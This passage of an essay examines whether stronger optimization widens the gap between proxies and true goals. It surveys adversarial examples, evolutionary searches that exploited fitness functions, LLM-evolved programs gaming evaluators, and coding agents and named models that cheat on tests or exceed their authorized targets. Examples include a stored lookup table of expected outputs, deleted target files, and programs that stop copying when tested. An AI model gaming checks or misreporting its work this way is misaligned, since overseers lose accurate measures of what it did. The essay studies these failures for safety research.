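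More recent networks have the same problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran gradient searches from random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 to 20 directions. The images from the search varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions by one estimate, and in at least 500 by another. Images that the classifier confidently labels "cat" therefore fill almost all of image space, and nearly any image is close to one.

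The first estimate partly reflects the noise that each search started from. But if the classifier had required an image resembling a real cat, the searches would have had to remove that noise. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern with CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text. The search reached a match score of 0.6, about twice what real photographs get for a simple description. The images it found for a meaningless string of letters varied as widely as those for real objects.

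### Training against the search

Robust training, also called adversarial training, is the main reply to adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran a gradient search at every training step to find the allowed change that most increased the network's error, then updated the network to label the altered image correctly. In symbols, they looked for the network that minimizes

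average over images of ( maximum over allowed changes of the error )

Training a classifier on altered images resembles retraining a reward model on a policy's latest answers, with the large advantage that the altered images need no new labels. A barely visible change does not alter what a photograph shows, so the original label is still correct.

The table gives the accuracy of two of their robust networks against searches of increasing strength. The search could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for digits, and by up to 8 levels for CIFAR-10.

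| Search | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| 1 step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | not reported | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | not reported | 45.8% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | not reported |
| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against gradient search. A single gradient step cut an ordinary digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 0.06% of images after a gradient search.

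When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step search with a large limit on pixel changes, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes that search produced but had no resistance to searches with many steps.

Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained networks to put fooling images in a separate class. On digits, the search still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But people had also made 70 recognizable pictures with the same type of drawing program, and the retrained network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the program's style, so its resistance may not extend to other kinds of search.

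### Why the curve levels off

Mądry and colleagues found that the network's error levelled off after a small number of steps. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final errors clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Later tests of robust networks gave similar results. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), going from 5 restarts to 20 lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, and in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), going from 100 steps to 1,000 made little difference. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) cautions that an accurate estimate of robustness may take thousands of steps.

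Much of this apparent saturation comes from the limit on how much the image can change. Once the search has found the worst image within the limit, more steps cannot help unless the limit is raised. On digits, the robust network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the limit passed the 0.3 used in training. If every pixel value can move by more than half its range, the search can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

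The levelling off in the table is therefore evidence about a small region around each photograph. For nearly half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the search found no error anywhere in that region, so robust training did reduce the gap there. To judge how the network behaves further away, people have to look at the images. Accuracy is not a valid measure there, because a heavily altered photograph may no longer show what its label says.

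A curve can also level off because the search is stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all reported to withstand strong searches. Seven removed the gradient, randomised it or otherwise made it unusable, so gradient search failed even though adversarial examples existed. When Athalye and colleagues adapted the search, accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of these defences and to 55% for the seventh. Accuracy held at 47% with the robust training of Mądry and colleagues, which did not interfere with the gradient.

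Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a stuck search, such as a one-step search that beats a longer one, or damage that doesn't increase when the search is allowed to change the image more. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a search can be stuck without showing any of them. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about proxies tested only under weak optimizers. Here the search was weak because of its method, and running it for longer would not have revealed the weakness.

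### What larger models and more data achieved

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, the combination of four search methods from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model at the usual limit had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, and none of the CIFAR-10 entries was newer than 2024. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, the average robust accuracy was 46.69%.

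Robust training also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. On average, robust models scored about 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Much of the progress came from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data. Their best model reached 73.71%, about 3 points above the previous record, after training on 500 million images. A model less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, did about 1 point better because it trained on more images.

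The fitted curves rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and better training methods could change it.

The ceiling seems to come partly from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered images that the best model got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original labels. In 39% of the invalid cases, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy would also be about 90%. This comparison probably makes people look more robust than they are, because the images were altered to fool the network and not the raters.

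*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls robustness to small, limited changes a "toy" problem that remained largely unsolved after a decade, and adds that many tests of defences still lack rigour.

### From classifiers to goals

People who expect learned goals to fail under strong optimization can take these results as a warning. A classifier's concept of a cat works well on photographs, but a search quickly finds images that score as cats and look like nothing recognizable. A learned model of what people want might likewise work well on ordinary plans and fail on the plans a strong optimizer finds. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment and argue that getting AI systems to behave as intended over all possible images and texts may be even harder.

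The opposing view is that these failures come from the classifiers' training. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran gradient searches on a robust ImageNet classifier and got varied, recognizable pictures of the requested classes, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. They suggest that robustness may lead to more human-aligned machine learning. Others have since used robust classifiers to steer image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that raising a robust classifier's score adds meaningful class features to an image, while raising an ordinary classifier's score makes meaningless changes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still uses the technique.

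Santurkar and colleagues limited their search. Each run started from a blurry image with the average look of its class, took 60 steps and stayed within a set distance of the start. The resulting images beat those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, on a quality score that depends on another classifier's confidence. They did much worse on a second measure, which compares generated images with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over between networks, so the search had inflated the first score, which was itself a proxy. In another test, a robust classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses did not work as intended.

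Nguyen and colleagues had suggested a different remedy: a model that also learned how likely an image is could discount its own confidence in images unlike any real one. This helped only a little on its own. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a classifier that also modelled its images was right 7.28% of the time after a search, compared with 55.08% for standard robust training. A single network combining the two ideas reached 66.12%.

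Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for inputs to the image generator BigGAN whose pictures would make two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, for example with one labelling a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for such pictures, 1,008 in all. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were usually recognizable. Each classifier matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another.

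The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and each person had to side with one of them. It is more informative that no classifier did better than the others, although their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Seventeen other robust models that played no part in making the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

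The generator kept the search among pictures that people could recognize, and the classifiers still often mislabelled them. Robust training can therefore greatly improve a proxy without making it match human judgment under a search for its mistakes. Robust training also depends on knowing in advance which changes don't affect the right answer. That rule is easy to state for pixels, but nobody has a comparable one for an AI agent's plans, since a small change to a plan can make a large difference to its outcome. However, these image searches could set every pixel freely and had exact gradients, or at least unlimited access to the scores. An agent acting in the world has far less control over what happens, so it may not reach some of the errors that a pixel search finds in a few steps.

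## Artificial evolution and the exploits it finds

Artificial evolution can search where there is no gradient to follow, for example among robot bodies or computer programs. It keeps a population of candidate designs and repeatedly makes altered copies of them, scores each copy with a fitness function, and keeps the high scorers as parents for the next generation. The fitness function is the proxy. If the goal is a robot that walks well, the fitness function might be how far the robot gets before it falls.

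Unlike draws in best-of-n, which each start afresh, each generation in artificial evolution builds on the last, so both improvements and loopholes accumulate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one candidate with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its flaw until further search is nearly pointless.

A search gets stronger when it tests more candidates, through larger populations, more generations or more separate runs. It also gets stronger when it can change more about each candidate. A search that can adjust only the rhythm of a robot's legs cannot change the robot's body, while one that writes whole programs may be able to interfere with its own test.

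### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised them. In one of them, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and the small neural networks that moved their joints. Sims wanted the creatures to walk or crawl, but the fitness function was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. A tall body has a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls, and some creatures added a somersault to keep going. Sims then let each creature settle before the measurement began, so being tall no longer helped.

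Peter Krcah had a similar problem twice while evolving creatures that jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height that the centre of gravity reached, and some tall towers scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before. They were long poles with heavy tops that kicked off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air.

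Other exploits relied on errors in a simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and it scored well if it stopped the aircraft with little stress on the machine or the pilot. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

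GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each version by the tests it passes. For one sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. After several generations, many versions got perfect scores at once, because one version had deleted the files and the test gave full marks when they were missing.

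Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs, but the programs then did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

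### Early exploits and missing denominators

These cases are good evidence that a fitness function can fail to match its goal, but much weaker evidence that the gap grows as optimization gets stronger. Sims's first creatures never walked, so they had no walking ability to lose, and there was no point at which further optimization began to make them worse at it.

Some of the exploits also appeared very early. Feldt had expected the braking problem to take many generations, but near-perfect scores came almost immediately. Lehman and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the researcher wanted, and finding a simple loophole does not require a strong search.

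Some cases better fit the claim that the gap grows as optimization gets stronger. A search that played the Atari game Q\*bert found an unknown bug that raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of another version of the game had not known about the bug after decades of play. But the account does not compare weaker and stronger searches on the same game, so it does not show how the gap changes with search strength.

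The cases Lehman and colleagues gathered also cannot show how often exploits happen. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and published 32 of the 90 they received as a "greatest hits" collection. People had no reason to send in runs that went as planned. Some of the 32 are not exploits. In one, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, so it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

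Ordinary papers underreport exploits, because researchers usually fix the problem and report only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. That would help, but estimating a trend would also require a record of how strong each search was.

### Patching the fitness function

Researchers usually responded to an exploit by patching the fitness function or the simulator and rerunning the search, and this often worked. After several patches, Sims's creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. Fixing GenProg's tests eventually led to properly repaired programs.

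Patching an exploit did not always work. William Punch used physicists' energy model to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Patching exploits makes the record hard to interpret because each patch changes the proxy, so a long search after three patches is not a stronger version of the first search. Patching also requires somebody to notice the exploit. Many exploits were obvious from a video or an implausibly good score.

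### Search driven by language models

In newer systems, a language model writes the altered copies. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and prompts a language model to improve on some of the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most and improved on several.

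They also saw it exploit flaws in their tests. Some tests were flawed because they checked a condition at only some points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a curve must never go below zero and the test checks a thousand points, the curve can dip below zero between them.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The paper calls reward hacking a frequent failure but gives no rate. One program defined a new type of list in which "length" meant something else. Exploits were common even though an AI reviewer looked for known loopholes before each search. The mathematicians often ran a short search, corrected the objective and started again.

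A language model can also write code that looks for its own evaluator. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task on which a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash found the scoring functions among those then running and tried to use them to compare its options. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That filter would miss exploits that scored below the cutoff and discard any genuine program that scored above it.

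### Studies that track true value

A few studies recorded how true value changed during the search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Over about 2,500 candidates, they tracked both the error that the search was minimizing, which was the proxy, and the error on separate test data, which stood for true value. The run closed about half of the gap between the starting probe's test error and a perfect score. The probes improved less on the test data than on the proxy, partly because the search favoured probes that scored well by luck on a noisy measure.

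In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (2016), Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues reported that there was an optimal amount of design effort for robot swarm control software. Past that point, optimizing the software further in simulation made the real robots perform worse, which they compare to overfitting. The difference between simulation and reality was enough to cause this decline, without any tampering with the test.

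*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a run in which an exploit replaced a good program partway through. The programs chose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its working memory when it has to discard most of them, and were scored on how well the model then answered a set of test questions. Two of four runs of 500 iterations reached 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the model scored with its full memory, because both programs kept everything. An edit had deleted the few characters of code that cut the list of entries down to the best ones, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. With the code corrected, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the paper's best method scored about 84.6.

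A longer run found a genuine program by iteration 1,073, with a score of 90.7. At iteration 1,264, an exploit using the same kind of deletion scored 95.6 and replaced it as the top-scoring program. Stopping at iteration 1,100 would have given a useful result. The apparent turning point comes from a single run, and two companion runs stalled before saving any results. The shorter runs also found the exploit within 500 iterations, so finding it did not require a long search.

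### Counting exploits across forty runs

The best evidence on search strength comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They tested three search strategies on five tasks, running each combination 40 separate times for 200 iterations. In one task, a program had to order database transactions to finish as quickly as possible, and its score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared.

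With a strategy called AdaEvolve, 2 of the 40 runs found programs that scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions and skipped the rest. The best scored 21,277, against 4,386 for the best program that scheduled everything. If someone picks k of the 40 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

1 − (40 − k)(39 − k) / (40 × 39)

| Runs | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
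| 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 40 | 100% |

Researchers usually run such a search once, or at most three times, so most of them would have missed this loophole. The estimate is based on only two cases, so the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

Doing more separate runs seemed to make the exploit more likely, but continuing each run for longer did not. AdaEvolve's best score on this task had stopped rising by iteration 40, so the two runs that found the exploit had apparently done so by then. The other 38 runs did not find it in 200 iterations.

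Another strategy, OpenEvolve, found a less obvious version of the exploit. Its best program skipped about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973. That is 13% above the best complete schedule, so it could easily pass for a modest improvement.

### Whether there is a trend

The argument that stronger search finds rarer loopholes is sound but incomplete. Each extra run, like each extra draw in best-of-n, is another chance to hit a loophole, and selection then favours the exploit because it scores so highly. A freer search can also reach loopholes that a restricted one cannot, so *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends limiting which parts of a program the language model may edit. The software needs to enforce these limits. In the memory experiment, comments in the program marked the code that chose the final list as off limits, but nothing enforced this, and the exploit at iteration 1,264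 rewrote that code.

However, stronger search also finds rarer good solutions. Oved and colleagues included the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With a strategy called EvoX, going from one run to forty raised the expected best score by 19%, and they report no exploit on this problem. Whether more search helps depends on whether the evaluator has a loophole that scores higher than the best genuine solution, and whether the search is strong enough to find it.

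A better search may also stay closer to familiar designs. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran evolutionary searches with 15 language models on eight tasks. The most successful models made frequent small improvements near solutions that already worked, while weaker ones moved between distant ideas. The study did not measure true value separately from fitness, so it cannot show which models would have exploited a flawed test. Staying close to a working program also does not reliably prevent exploits, since the memory exploit came from deleting a few characters.

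The published reports are too uneven to combine into a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues that reports of reward hacking should state the number of independent runs, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Most of the cases above lack at least one of these details. Oved and colleagues are unusual in having enough runs to estimate a rate.

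Kramár and colleagues recommend running several searches of increasing length, tracking measures that the search does not optimize, and finding out why those measures lag before going further. This would produce the kind of curve missing from the older anecdotes. These searches can still miss a rare loophole. Three trial runs of AdaEvolve would have missed the one in the transaction task about 85% of the time.

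## Whether more capable agents and longer searches game their tests more

Evolutionary searches get stronger by trying more candidates. An agent that writes software can also get stronger by using a better model. These changes may affect the gap differently. A longer search gives the same agent more chances to hit a loophole. A more capable agent is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at doing the job properly, so it may need them less often.

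### Small agents in simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents game their proxies more. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, an Atari shooting game and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They wrote nine proxies, each paired with an explicit goal so that they could calculate the true value. Some proxies gave the right factors the wrong weights, some measured a related quantity, and some covered only part of the environment.

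"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes experiments that mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to get higher proxy scores, but for five of the nine proxies they scored lower on the true goal. In four of those five cases the true score fell abruptly because the larger networks behaved in a completely different way.

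In one traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The agent controlled cars waiting to join a highway. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stayed stopped on the ramp. Stopping scores higher because it keeps the other cars moving faster. Suppose 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second if nobody merges and at 28 if one car joins them. If the car merges, all 21 cars average 28. If it stays on the ramp, it never finishes its commute, but the average rises to 20 × 30 / 21, or 28.6.

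Tests of the small networks alone would have given little warning of this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy, but each of their detectors performed close to chance on at least one of five tasks.

But the other four proxies showed no such fall. One of the Atari proxies rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true value was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points, so the proxy and the true value rose together. (Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

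Some of the falls in true value also depend on a debatable choice of goal. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the goal was a low cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. At the paper's prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Many patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk. The highway example is weak for another reason. Average speed was the only proxy tested that correlated negatively with its goal, so a check against a few true values might have ruled it out. The other proxies Pan and colleagues checked had positive correlations, and true value still fell for some of them.

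They also varied training time, how finely the agent could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. In the Atari game, with a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly, true value rose and then fell as training continued. Yet the paper's summary of the nine proxies lists no loss for either Atari proxy, so a proxy can look safe or unsafe depending on which kind of strength the experimenter varies. In the traffic simulation, finer control lowered true value but barely changed the proxy score, so the growing gap was not visible from the proxy score alone.

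### Coding agents with visible and held-out tests

Today's coding agents are far more capable than these networks, and their proxy is usually a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run repeatedly while improving its program.

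The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features but added no requirements beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. Every model had a gap between its visible and held-out scores, but stronger models had smaller gaps, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found in most of their cases. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, which is a crude measure of programming ability.

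The gap was also larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The R² was 0.21, so length explains only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as people give agents longer projects. That may well be right, but the size of a task is not a measure of optimization strength. Longer programs are harder to write, and in SpecBench the visible tests also covered them much more thinly:

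| Length of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

A set of 54 tests is a worse proxy for a working kernel than a set of 53 is for a working parser. The result is useful to anyone who plans to rely on tests for large projects, but it is not evidence of how the gap on a fixed task changes as the optimizer gets stronger.

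### Exploitation or incompetence

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But very few programs by an honest but mediocre programmer would pass both. Visible scores were nearly all close to 100%, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the held-out score. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore almost the same as the finding that they write better programs.

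The failures that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand point mostly to incompetence, and deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

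Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. If agents neglect combinations of features only because no visible test rewards them, adding visible tests for those combinations should close the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points on a C compiler task and barely changed on several others, which suggests that on those tasks the agents could not get the combinations right even when visible tests covered them.

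Whether the gap comes from incompetence or exploitation matters for forecasting, because a gap caused by incompetence should shrink as models improve, while one caused by exploitation may not. It matters less to a developer who sees only the visible tests, since the program is equally broken either way.

SpecBench does contain one extreme exploit, also on the C compiler task. An agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test program and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search strategy chose the table because its visible score was higher, so the extra search reduced the held-out score from 43% to zero.

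### What longer searches do

That compiler example comes from a single run. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step of the search across all runs, and the typical gap never closed. Two of the three coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, started with smaller gaps that clearly grew in later steps. The 90th-percentile gap also often grew. The typical gap changed less over the search under a strategy that keeps revising one program and saves the best-scoring version.

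As at School A, the gap can grow while true value rises, if the visible score rises faster. So the gaps measured at each step are good evidence that longer searches don't make up for weak tests, but weaker evidence that they make programs worse.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting where earlier researchers had reported that performance itself declined. Its agents entered 30 past machine learning competitions, building a model for each and improving it for up to three days. True performance was the percentile rank the final entry would have reached on the competition's leaderboard. Earlier work had attributed the decline to overfitting, meaning that the agents tuned their entries to quirks of the data used to score them.

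Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise. In the earlier setup, each agent chose how to split the data and reported its own score, so some entries won because of a lucky split and others because of a bug. In one case, faulty scoring code gave an entry a perfect score regardless of the data, so no real improvement could beat it. The researchers replaced this setup with a fixed data split whose labels the agents never saw, a separate scoring program, and another reserved set of data for choosing the final entry.

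| Search time | Percentile rank, agents score themselves | Percentile rank, fixed hidden scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues say the self-scored runs peaked early and then got worse. The averages at 24 and 72 hours look more like a plateau than a decline, since the standard errors are about 4 points. With hidden scoring, the rank kept rising. It also rose when they chose the final entry using the same data that had guided the search, which is good evidence against overfitting, at least for searches of this length. They warn that overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

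The experiment does not fully separate noise from gaming, because hidden scoring removed both lucky splits and any chance for an agent to inflate its own score. Noise also falls under Goodhart's law here, since choosing the luckiest of many entries is regressional Goodhart. But hidden scoring was a simple remedy, and it worked across a search 24 times as long as the shortest one.

SpecBench's tests were also fixed, but the gap remained. The results probably differ because the hidden scoring data in *AIRA2* was a random sample of the same kind of data as the final test, so its errors were mostly due to chance. SpecBench's visible tests systematically left out combinations of features, which consistent scoring can't correct.

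In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), language models built AI agents for simulated businesses, for example to check invoices or rebook flights. In one setup, the model also wrote its own benchmark and kept a new version of its agent only if the score on that benchmark rose. The score became nearly perfect in 86 of 132 builds, after an average of 2.5 rounds of testing. In 26 builds it was nearly perfect from the start, which left almost nothing to optimize.

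In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the builders' own scores rose by an average of 16.9 points from the first version to the last, while the held-out scores rose by 3.2. On the invoice task, the builder's score rose by 54.9 points and the held-out score did not change. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11, so the proxy predicted the direction of change fairly well but its size very poorly. These benchmarks had a median of only 7.5 test cases, and with eight cases, one extra success raises the score by 12.5 points.

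The gap therefore grew by nearly 14 points while true value rose a little, which is not overoptimization. It is unclear whether the optimizing was worthwhile. Claude Opus 5 scored higher without the optimizing when it ran in the researchers' own software (55.7% against 44.7%), but higher with it in Anthropic's Claude Code (59.1% against 51.7%). These figures use the lowest score across three builds, so one unusable build reduces a task's result to zero, and a few failures can swing the comparison.

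Resource use is not a reliable measure of strength for such agents. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents with the same underlying model for 100 steps on each of 18 machine learning problems. Neither the number of tokens an agent used nor its running time was significantly associated with its held-out improvement, but agents that improved early tended to finish higher.

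### Rates of cheating across model generations

Average gaps mix cheating with honest failure, so some newer tests count cheating directly by planting a loophole and recording whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models text games and a simulated file system with loopholes, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game code. The software could detect exactly when a model read the file or exploited the bug.

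Average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. More capable models did not clearly cheat more. The correlation between a model's cheating rate and how often it won without cheating is about 0.3 across the 12 models, and drops to about 0.1 without the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B.

Difficulty mattered more, as most models cheated more when Roth and colleagues made three games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Longer exposure also mattered. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games, they often took several games to find the solution file and nearly always kept using it after that, so a test of one short game would miss much of this behaviour.

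Anthropic has measured cheating on coding problems that are impossible to solve, so an honest model has to fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's most capable at the time. *Section 4a*, which summarizes the card's alignment tests, gives the rates at which Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on these problems.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test that used environments with planted shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a related behaviour. OpenAI's test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to act on, which is closer to breaking rules than to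 gaming a score.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted loopholes in text games | GPT-5-Codex: 23.3% | GPT-5.4: 8.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| One environment with a planted shortcut | Claude Fable 5.1: 57% | Claude Fable 5.2: 34% |
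| Going beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rates fell in every row, although the rows measure different things and the models within a row may differ in many ways besides age. The decline has not been steady. In the text games, OpenAI's o3, which is older than GPT-5-Codex, cheated 16.0% of the time.

Greater competence could explain part of the fall in cheating. If models cheat more on harder tasks, a stronger model that finds the same task easier should cheat less. This cannot explain the fall on impossible problems, which no model can solve, though a stronger model may recognise sooner that a problem is impossible and say so. Changes in training could plausibly explain the rest.

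Training can also raise the rate of exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning after the initial training raised it from 0.6% to 13.9%. The table, however, compares finished products that differ in size, data and training. Measuring the effect of training against cheating would take two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

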